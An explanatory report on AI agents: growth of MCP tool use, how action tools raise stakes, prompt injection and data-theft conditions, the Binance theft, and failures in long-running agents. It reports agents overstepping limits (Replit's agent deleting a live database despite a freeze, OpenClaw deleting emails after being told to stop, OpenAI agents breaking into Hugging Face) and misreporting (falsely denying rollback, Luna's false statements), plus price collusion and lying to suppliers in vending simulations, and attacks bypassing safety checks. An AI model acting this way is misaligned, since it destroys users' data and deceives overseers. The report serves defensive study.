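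These percentages look better than they are, since some agreement happens by chance. About 68% of the servers are for software and IT. Two people who assigned fields at random in the right proportions would agree almost half the time. Stein therefore also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among the human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.7 for direct impact but about 0.3 for field of work and generality. The split between action and perception is therefore fairly reliable, but people often disagreed with each other about what counts as a general tool.

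Stein used downloads to estimate how much people use the tools. NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software, had monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers, which contain 42,498 tools. These are the main changes:

| | At the start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
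| Action tools' share of use | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General tools' share of use | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers built with AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The growth in action tools came mostly from general tools that control browsers and computers. Half of all published tools only read data and 36% are action tools, but people download action tools far more. On servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google, action tools rose even faster, from 21% of use to 71%. The trend is not limited to hobby projects, but these companies' servers account for more than half of all downloads, so their figures are not an independent check on the overall trend.

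Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business and finance came second, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. The number of servers that can make payments grew 34-fold, but the total number of tools grew 36-fold in the same period, so payment servers did not clearly become a larger share of what is available.

Stein also estimated the stakes of action tools from an O\*NET survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems management. Finance was the exception, with more tools than expected for a high-stakes field. In high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to cover the less critical tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

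Stein identified servers built with AI assistance by looking for traces of coding agents in each project's first month, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. Of the servers with such traces, 69% pointed mainly to Claude. This method misses many AI-assisted servers. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified 85 of the introductory documents as AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those 85. Part of the rise from 6% to 62% may also reflect easier detection, because some coding agents sign their work automatically. But a change this large is hard to explain by signatures alone, and it means the supply of new tools depends less and less on how fast people can write them.

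### What downloads cannot show

A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. A developer might install one to try it and never open it again, and an automated system might install the same server every time it starts a new virtual machine. Downloads also can't show whether an agent completed its task or a person approved its actions.

Installation counts also don't show which tools an agent used. Stein counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a browser server with 20 tools adds ten times as many uses as installing a search server with two. The 65% figure for action tools could be too high if the most popular action servers have more tools than other servers.

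The figures also depend heavily on a few servers. On NPM, the top 13 account for 79% of downloads, so mislabeling one of them could noticeably change the result. The rise in action tools probably reflects the success of a few browser and coding servers more than a trend across the thousands of others.

Other errors make the rise in action tools look too small. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. A server that at first only read data and later gained action tools is therefore counted as having had them from the start, which makes the early share of action tools look too high.

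The download figures leave out large parts of the market, including companies' private tools, the ready-made connectors in products like ChatGPT, remote servers, which people use without downloading, and tools built into an agent, such as the one Codex uses to run commands. Software probably makes up a smaller share of actual use than of downloads, because the people who download servers are mostly developers. On Smithery, which also counts the use of remote servers, software and IT made up 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads. The July 2026 version of MCP makes remote servers easier to run, so downloads may become less representative.

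Users' locations are also uncertain. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, roughly 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China. But these figures come only from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western, and an internet address may give the location of a rented server rather than that of the person using it.

Public tools are useful as an early sign of what agents will be able to do. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own product four months later, and OpenAI did so in August 2025.

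This kind of monitoring will reveal less as general tools spread, because a browser download doesn't show whether the agent will read the news or move money. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", published instructions that tell an agent how to use its tools for a particular job. This would still miss tools that agents build for themselves as needed.

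## How tools widen the harm an agent can cause

If a chatbot wrongly tells an accountant that an invoice is unpaid, the accountant can check before sending any money. An agent that makes the same mistake and has access to the company's bank account may pay the invoice again. Action tools, which now account for most of the tool use that Stein estimated, remove the person's chance to catch the mistake before the agent acts on it.

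### Which actions can be undone

The damage from a wrong action depends on how much is at stake and on whether anyone can reverse it:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Renaming a draft | Sending a colleague the wrong meeting time |
| High stakes | Blocking an employee's account | Transferring a company's cryptocurrency |

Many actions can only be partly undone. Nobody can take back an email once it arrives, but the sender can follow up with a correction. That is enough to fix a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help if the email contained a customer list. The same tool can therefore do trivial or serious damage, depending on what the agent writes and to whom.

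Overwriting a file that has a backup is reversible only if the backup is recent, the agent cannot delete it, and someone notices the mistake before the backup expires.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends largely on the payment system. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer. Nobody can cancel a completed cryptocurrency transfer, though exchanges can sometimes freeze the money at its destination. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, and about $2.85 billion of it (about 45%) was frozen or intercepted within a week, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

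Even though reading a file changes nothing, it can lead to harm if the agent can also send data out. The file's contents may end up with a stranger, and restoring a backup can't undo that.

One way to combine these factors is

expected loss = p × h × (1 − r)

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, h is the damage, and r is the share of the damage that someone can repair. Suppose an agent overwrites the wrong file 1% of the time and makes a wrong payment 0.1% of the time, and either mistake costs $1,000. If backups recover 95% of the file's value and nothing recovers the payment, the expected loss is $0.50 per file and $1 per payment. The payments are riskier even though the agent gets them wrong a tenth as often.

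Stakes are harder to measure. Stein's occupation-based ratings class a tool that grades students in bulk as low-stakes (below 50 out of 100), and one that manages workspace permissions and sends emails as high-stakes (above 75). Yet a student could lose a university place because of a wrong grade, while most emails matter very little. The ratings are useful for tracking a whole market, but an agent's owner has to judge individual actions.

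### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Replit's agent builds apps from plain-language requests. Lemkin had spent more than a week building an app with it and had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

The agent still ran a command that erased the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data, but the feature worked when Lemkin tried it.

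Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the prompt that nothing outside the model enforced. The agent still had the tool and credentials to delete the data. Stein attributes such incidents to agents having tools for irreversible actions. That explanation seems right but incomplete, since a more careful model with the same tools might have left the database alone.

The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done as much damage as the deletion, because Lemkin would not have restored the data if he had believed it.

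Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent developing an app would not work on the app's real data. This protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions again. Replit also announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

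### Why an agent may follow a stranger's instructions

Nobody was attacking Lemkin's agent, but agents can also be attacked deliberately through prompt injection, which works because a model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Developers can label the parts of the prompt and train the model to give the user's words priority. But the labels are tokens too, and the model's learned tendency to respect them can fail.

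Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats something a user typed as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. No comparably complete fix exists for language models, because they have to interpret a document, including any instructions in it, to summarise it.

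Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker. Developers who confuse the two may think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer. In prompt injection, the user is often the victim and may not have to do anything for the attack to work. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose data without the user clicking on anything. If an agent saves planted instructions in its memory, they may also affect later sessions.

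### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

A single email account provides all three. It contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent can use it to write to anyone. Willison's other example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read comments from the public, access private projects and publish changes.

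Agents with several narrower tools can also meet the conditions. Suppose 30% of tools meet each condition, independently of the others. The chance that n tools together meet all three is then

(1 − 0.7^n)^3

The formula gives 3% for one tool, 28% for three, 58% for five and 92% for ten. In practice the conditions often occur together, as they do in email, so even a small set of tools is riskier than the formula suggests.

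When researchers reported such flaws in products like ChatGPT and Slack, the companies usually fixed them quickly by blocking the route through which data could leave. But someone who combines tools from several sources may open a new route that none of the companies knows about. For example, a calendar tool and a web search tool can each be reasonably safe alone without anyone having checked whether they are safe together. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools in this way.

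These conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or make a payment needs just planted text and a suitable action tool. Stein mentions criminals who manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

In results from 2026, attacks on agents range from never succeeding to succeeding in most attempts. Much of the difference comes from the agent's task and how hard the attacker tries.

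Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in several settings before its release in February. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. But when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

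If the 200 attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The observed rate of 78.6% is about what eight independent attempts would produce, since 1 − 0.822^8 = 0.79. Attacks therefore seem to fail nearly every time in some situations and succeed within a few tries in others. An attacker probably gains less by repeating an attack than by finding an agent in a vulnerable situation.

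Later models resist prompt injection better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that in Anthropic's coding tests, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defences, and these tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's largest agent-safety improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to prompt injection, with gains in coding, computer use and browser use.

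OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resistance to direct injection but 97.13% for indirect injection, according to Cross. The indirect figure matters more for agents that read outside material. If every planted text had an independent 2.87% chance of working, 24 of them would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that real attempts aren't independent, so this estimate may overstate the risk for a well-protected agent and understate it for a vulnerable one.

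A good test score is also weak evidence of safety against attacks that the test didn't include. Claude Code has an auto mode that replaces the usual requests for approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against it, and none succeeded. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks drawn from the same set, and Rehberger was looking for one outside it.

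OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the commonly used tests as saturated: the latest models pass nearly all of them. OpenAI trained another model to find new attacks. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, built *FrontierBreach* around long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find weaknesses, but its tasks resemble office work more closely than short tests do.

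The most encouraging result comes from a public challenge in which Irarrázaval invited anyone to email an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant's only special protection was a few lines of instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secret, according to Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*.

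Attacking the assistant was harder in the challenge than it would be in ordinary use. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers learned little from their failures. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it more likely to treat other emails in the same batch as suspicious, until Irarrázaval had it process each email separately. The result is good evidence that casual attacks on a strong model usually fail, but weaker evidence about how an agent would handle one carefully written email when it isn't expecting an attack.

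In 2025, Willison dismissed filters that claimed to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. The best models now do much better in published tests, but an agent's owner can't use those tests to predict which attack will succeed.

### Acting with someone else's permissions

An agent usually works through its owner's accounts. When it opens a file, the file server checks whether the owner has access, not who wanted the file opened. The Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in the column *AI & Law*, gives the example of an assistant that summarises a business partner's document and finds a hidden instruction to send out the customer list. The assistant passes every access check because it has a right to the list, even though the partner doesn't.

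Computer scientists call it the confused deputy problem when a program uses its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. If an agent reads its owner's incoming email, anyone who knows the address has some chance of using the owner's permissions.

The problem can arise without any planted text. Suppose a company gives an agent an administrator's account and lets all its staff ask questions. A new employee could ask for everyone's salaries, and only the model's judgement would stand in the way. A safer system would allow each request only the permissions that the agent and the person asking both have:

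allowed = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

This works for the new employee because the system identifies who is asking, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. If a manager asks for a summary of a document that contains a planted instruction, the system treats the request as coming from the manager and allows any action the manager is allowed to take.

### Tools from third parties

Every outside tool also requires some trust in the people who write and maintain it. Whoever controls a tool server can put text into every conversation through its tool descriptions, and can add more through the results its tools return. A server that runs on the user's computer is ordinary software, so it may be able to read files there without going through the model.

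Checking a server once is not enough, because a later update could make it harmful. An honest developer might sell the project or lose control of the account used to publish it. The few servers that dominate downloads are attractive targets because one bad update could reach a large share of users. They also get the most scrutiny, while few people are likely to have inspected the thousands of servers that hardly anyone downloads.

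Attackers can also target the programs that people use to install AI tools. That was how the Binance theft began.

### The Binance theft

In June 2026, an engineer on Binance's wallet team wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a widely used program for installing other software (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*). Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

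In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a job-hunting site. After interviews with a fake company, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer, and the assignment contained malicious code. The fullest account of what followed is by Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*:

1. On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools. Through it, they compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third one.
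2. On the first engineer's computer they found an access token that allowed its holder to start new programs on Binance's servers.
3. On October 29, they logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to start a program, and launched the attack.
4. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent them 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

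Other currencies followed, including bitcoin. Binance received an alert and moved to suspend withdrawals, but some unauthorised transfers still went through. The last came almost four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation.

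Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only the use of the victim's own AI tool was new in the Binance hack. The rest of the attack used familiar techniques such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

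Lee thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, because the exchange was such a difficult target. But Lee's column appeared the day before Binance published its findings, which fit better with Segal's view that the attack didn't need AI. The attackers may still have used it, and Landymore suggests that they might have generated the photos and videos they used to win the second engineer's trust.

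It's also unclear how much the AI tool contributed, because Muncaster doesn't explain how the attackers got from the tool to the other two computers. They might have tricked a model or used access that the tool already had. Either way, the tool connected one engineer's computer to two others that were closer to the wallets, so the theft is better evidence about connections and permissions than about prompt injection.

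### What the safeguards cost

Training and filters make an attack less likely to work, while limits on permissions reduce the damage if one succeeds, even when the model doesn't detect it. Lee argues that companies should limit what an AI system can access and where it can send data, as well as telling it to ignore outside instructions.

The oldest rule of this kind is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. Lee suggests separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. For data theft, removing any one of Willison's three conditions is enough, so the owner can give up whichever the job needs least:

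- A research agent can browse the web without access to private files. It then can't compare what it finds with the company's own figures.
- An agent for internal records can work without outside material, but it is no use for answering customers.
- An email assistant can write drafts and leave the sending to its owner. If the owner checks 50 drafts a day for 30 seconds each, that takes 25 minutes.

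An agent can also have its own account instead of using its owner's. The logs then show which actions were the agent's, and the owner can cut off its access without losing their own. Somebody has to share each folder and calendar with the new account, and the agent gets stuck when they forget one. The account also has to be more limited than the owner's, because giving a separate account full administrator rights makes an accident easier to investigate but doesn't reduce the harm.

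Asking for confirmation takes little of the owner's time if it applies only to actions that are hard to reverse. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, approving everything takes 67 minutes. If only five actions are hard to reverse, approving just those takes less than two minutes. But the scaffold has to identify those five, which is difficult when the same email tool sends both meeting times and customer lists. An automatic check takes none of the owner's time, but attackers can target it, as Rehberger did.

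Isolation means running an agent, or any code it downloads, in an environment that can't reach the owner's files and accounts. Segal recommends running unknown code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. That takes almost no effort for a coding test, and Segal thinks it would have defeated the fake interview entirely. Isolation is harder for an agent that has to work with real customers' data. It also has to be set up correctly. OpenAI's agents found a way back onto the internet in July 2026, and Anthropic had left some of its security tests connected by mistake.

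Most of the published measurements concern training and filters. In the graphical interface tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts by just over a quarter. An attacker cannot use an agent to steal data if the agent has no way to send anything out, however often the planted text works. This is hard to guarantee when the agent has a browser, since almost any request to an outside website can carry data.

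Companies also have to keep the limits in place when they want their agents to do more. Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said in November that the exchange had loosened some permissions during its 2026 push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't report that this contributed to the theft. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, and plans to give employees only the information their jobs require.

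## How agents run continuously and what that changes

Even with the same tools, an agent can do more damage the longer it runs unsupervised. It takes more actions and so makes more mistakes, and each mistake has longer to spread before someone finds it. Long sessions also bring failures that rarely happen in short ones, such as losing the user's instructions.

### What continuous operation is

An agent in continuous operation works with nobody present, but its tasks don't have to be long and it doesn't need much autonomy. For example, an agent might start at 2 a.m. every night, read the day's sales figures and draft a one-page report. It may do this for years, though each job takes only a few minutes. Its owner can give it read-only access to the figures and have someone approve each report before it goes out.

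If a programmer watches an agent spend four hours rewriting a large program, the task is long, but it isn't continuous operation, because the programmer is there to interrupt.

### What keeps an agent running

A coding agent on a laptop stops when its user shuts the laptop down. In the cloud, the same agent runs on a rented machine with its own copy of the project and keeps working after the user goes home. It can also start without a person, either on a schedule, such as every night to update the project's third-party components, or whenever an event occurs, such as a new bug report arriving.

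OpenClaw is an always-on assistant that people usually run on a spare computer or a server. Its owner gives it access to things like email and a calendar, and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. A feature called a heartbeat also lets it act without a message from its owner. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes this as a scheduled turn in the main conversation, in which the model can raise anything that needs attention. By default, a heartbeat runs every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. In newer versions, the heartbeat is a scheduled job named "Proactive check", which the owner can edit or permanently delete.

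Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes two ways to run its Hermes agent repeatedly. A heartbeat continues the current conversation with everything in it, while a scheduled job starts a new session each time. The new session starts with complete instructions but has no information about earlier work unless someone, or the agent itself, saved it.

Agents save information for later use in memory files, which are usually plain text, and the model itself doesn't change. For example, an assistant might write down that its owner dislikes morning meetings, then read the file again the next week.

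A conversation that continues for days will fill its context window many times. Each time, the scaffold compresses the history, which developers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scaffolds do this when the window is about 90 to 95% full. The model usually writes the summary that replaces the history. In the paper's experiments, which triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's models went through 15 to 28 compactions in a single run.

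An agent can also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which work in parallel with their own context windows and report back. This keeps the main agent's history short. It also multiplies the number of actions per hour, and the main agent sees only what the sub-agents report.

### How running time adds up

If an agent has the same small chance of a serious error at every action, then

expected errors = actions per hour × hours × error rate

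Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour and makes one serious error per 100,000 actions:

| | Hours a year | Actions a year | Expected serious errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour each working day | 250 | 25,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| All day, every day | 8,760 | 876,000 | 8.8 | over 99.9% |

The first user would probably go a year without a serious error and might conclude that the agent never makes them, while the second, using the same agent, would see one about every six weeks.

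The expected number of serious errors depends on how many actions an agent takes rather than how many hours it runs. An assistant that wakes every 30 minutes does so 17,520 times a year. If it takes five actions each time, it would make about 0.9 serious errors a year on average, a tenth as many as an agent that never pauses.

The time it takes to notice an error matters as well:

actions after an error = actions per hour × delay in hours

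If an agent takes 100 actions an hour, it takes about eight more actions before someone watching it notices an error five minutes later. If the owner checks once a day, the average delay is 12 hours, or 1,200 actions. If an error happens at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody sees it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent takes 6,300 more actions in the meantime.

Over a year, the agent that runs for an hour each working day takes about two actions between an error and its discovery. The agent that runs all the time and is checked daily takes about 10,500. It runs 35 times as long but takes about 5,000 times as many of these actions, because its errors also take longer to discover.

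Most of those 10,500 actions may be harmless. If the agent sends one email to the wrong person, its later work doesn't make that mistake worse. But if it saves a wrong exchange rate, every invoice it writes afterwards is wrong too. In July 2026, eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the security alert that led OpenAI to discover them.

The second agent also does 35 times as much work, and people doing that work would make errors too, so the 8.8 errors alone don't show that continuous operation is a bad idea. But the delay is longer because nobody is there, not because the agent does more work, and human workers on a night shift would at least have colleagues present.

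The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same however long the agent runs. Compaction is one reason to doubt this.

### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described screenshots in which Yue told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. and it continued. Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to stop it.

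The incident seems well established, although the evidence comes mainly from Yue's own posts. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes only an attempt to delete them. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford described the deletion of an entire inbox at a conference about a week after the incident.

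Yue's explanation was that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary left out the instruction to wait. But Yue wasn't completely sure. In a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue described trying to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files beforehand, and possibly missing one.

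In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction alone could cause this. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b an inbox and told it to suggest deletions but not to act. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compressed it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

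The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It did so in two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, possibly because a summary can change the task as well as drop the instruction. In one session, the summary had turned "suggest deletions" into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

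Rules seem to disappear more easily than goals because the model writes its summary in order to continue the work. It can't continue without the goal, but it can continue without a rule and end up breaking it. A coding agent can also recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues found this pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Compaction lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In a separate experiment, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary,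 GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

More frequent compaction hardly changed the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a company that judges its agents only by their finished work would not notice that the rules had been lost.

Estimates of how much survives vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of such instructions survived, but they mostly used small open models and a single instruction in a very long history. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt that told it to keep safety rules. The paper found that 53% of the rules survived one round and 10% survived five. If each round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, 4% would have survived five, so the later rounds removed a somewhat smaller share on average than the first.

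An agent that has lost a rule from its context may still comply with it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule and later asked for something the rule prohibited. None broke the rule while it was in their context, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time. The increase was 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but only 6 points for rules against actions such as destroying a live database, which models often refuse to do anyway. Compaction is therefore most dangerous for rules specific to one company or user, since no model could have learned them in training.

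*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a starker contrast. Agents never overstepped their limits when the compressed history included those limits, but did so 87% of the time when it left them out. Both experiments gave the agent an opportunity to break the missing rule, which may not come up in an ordinary week, so these rates overstate how often agents would break rules in everyday use. Salle and colleagues also found that the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they started.

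Chen made the basic repair by copying the rule word for word into the prompt after every compaction, which took only about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Rules also survived in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many scaffolds never compress. Recognising a rule is harder, since Yue's was half a sentence in a chat. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to pick out such remarks, and it preserved more than 90% of them.

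Even when an instruction is preserved, an agent can still ignore it, as Replit's agent did with Jason Lemkin's code freeze. If Yue's agent had had permission to label emails but not to delete them, it couldn't have deleted any, even after losing the instruction.

### False and outdated memories

Memory files survive compaction, but they can still mislead an agent. Many systems periodically merge and rewrite the entries to keep the files short. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested 49 combinations of memory system and model, and in 48 of them this rewriting kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. For example, "an unverified email gives new bank details for the supplier" might become "the supplier has new bank details". An agent paying the next invoice would then act on a memory that looks more reliable than its source was. The unauthorised actions stopped when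 the system stored a label with each memory recording how much authority that memory had.

Nobody has to attack the agent for this to happen, although an attacker can also plant a false memory through prompt injection.

An agent's accurate memories also go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in tests where facts later reversed, agents that only added entries to their memory did worse than agents with no memory. Removing the entries that new facts contradicted kept the agents accurate. Outdated entries matter little in an afternoon of coding, but many prices, passwords and job titles will change while an assistant runs for a year.

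### Drifting from the goal

An agent may gradually stop following instructions it still remembers, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift when they faced competing goals over histories of more than 100,000 tokens.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated hedge fund with the goal of maximising profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions instead. The researchers measured drift as

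drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in low-emission stocks) / total money

An agent's score is the share of its money that it has switched from profitable stocks to low-emission ones, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted toward low-emission stocks, but the scores of the newer models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at almost zero for 30 steps.

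The models did much worse when they took over a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning typically identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a longer test where the agent had to switch goals partway through, only GPT-5.1 did. Several models in that test invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they already held.

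This resembles Sinha and colleagues' finding that models repeat their own arithmetic mistakes. It suggests that drift depends less on how long an agent runs than on what has accumulated in its history. A company that upgrades an always-on agent to a better model may therefore keep the old model's bad habits unless it also starts a new history.

The study is somewhat reassuring about agents that start well, but its newest model was GPT-5.1 and its longest runs lasted only 52 steps, about the number of half-hourly heartbeats in one day.

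### Agents that run shops

The longest public tests come from Andon Labs, an AI safety company that has agents run businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's simulation, in which an agent operates a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent's tasks include negotiating with suppliers and dealing with late deliveries.

A July 2026 version of the vending machine simulation had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete on the same street and let them email one another. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements, far more than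 the others, and lied to suppliers (*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, 2026).

The problem arose because the agents kept to their goal of making money for the whole simulated year, not because their goal drifted. Nobody told them to agree on a minimum price. The idea came up in their emails, and in many countries two businesses that made such an agreement would be breaking the law. Someone who inspected only one agent might see only a sensible price.

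Newer models aren't reliably better behaved in this simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and also earned less. Less than two weeks later, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier, more deceptive models. An agent may also behave differently if it suspects the customers aren't real.

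Andon Labs has also opened real businesses. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000, a company card and a shop with a three-year lease. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that there were no customers when a reporter visited in September.

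Luna's trouble with one employee shows that an agent can fail even when its memory is intact. Luna had written an attendance policy, then lost track of it while the employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no further action. The policy was still in its memory, but nothing prompted Luna to look for it until Andon Labs told it to search for its own rules. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

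The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports more serious complaints. Luna, the AI store manager, made false statements about what it had done, watched staff through cameras and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

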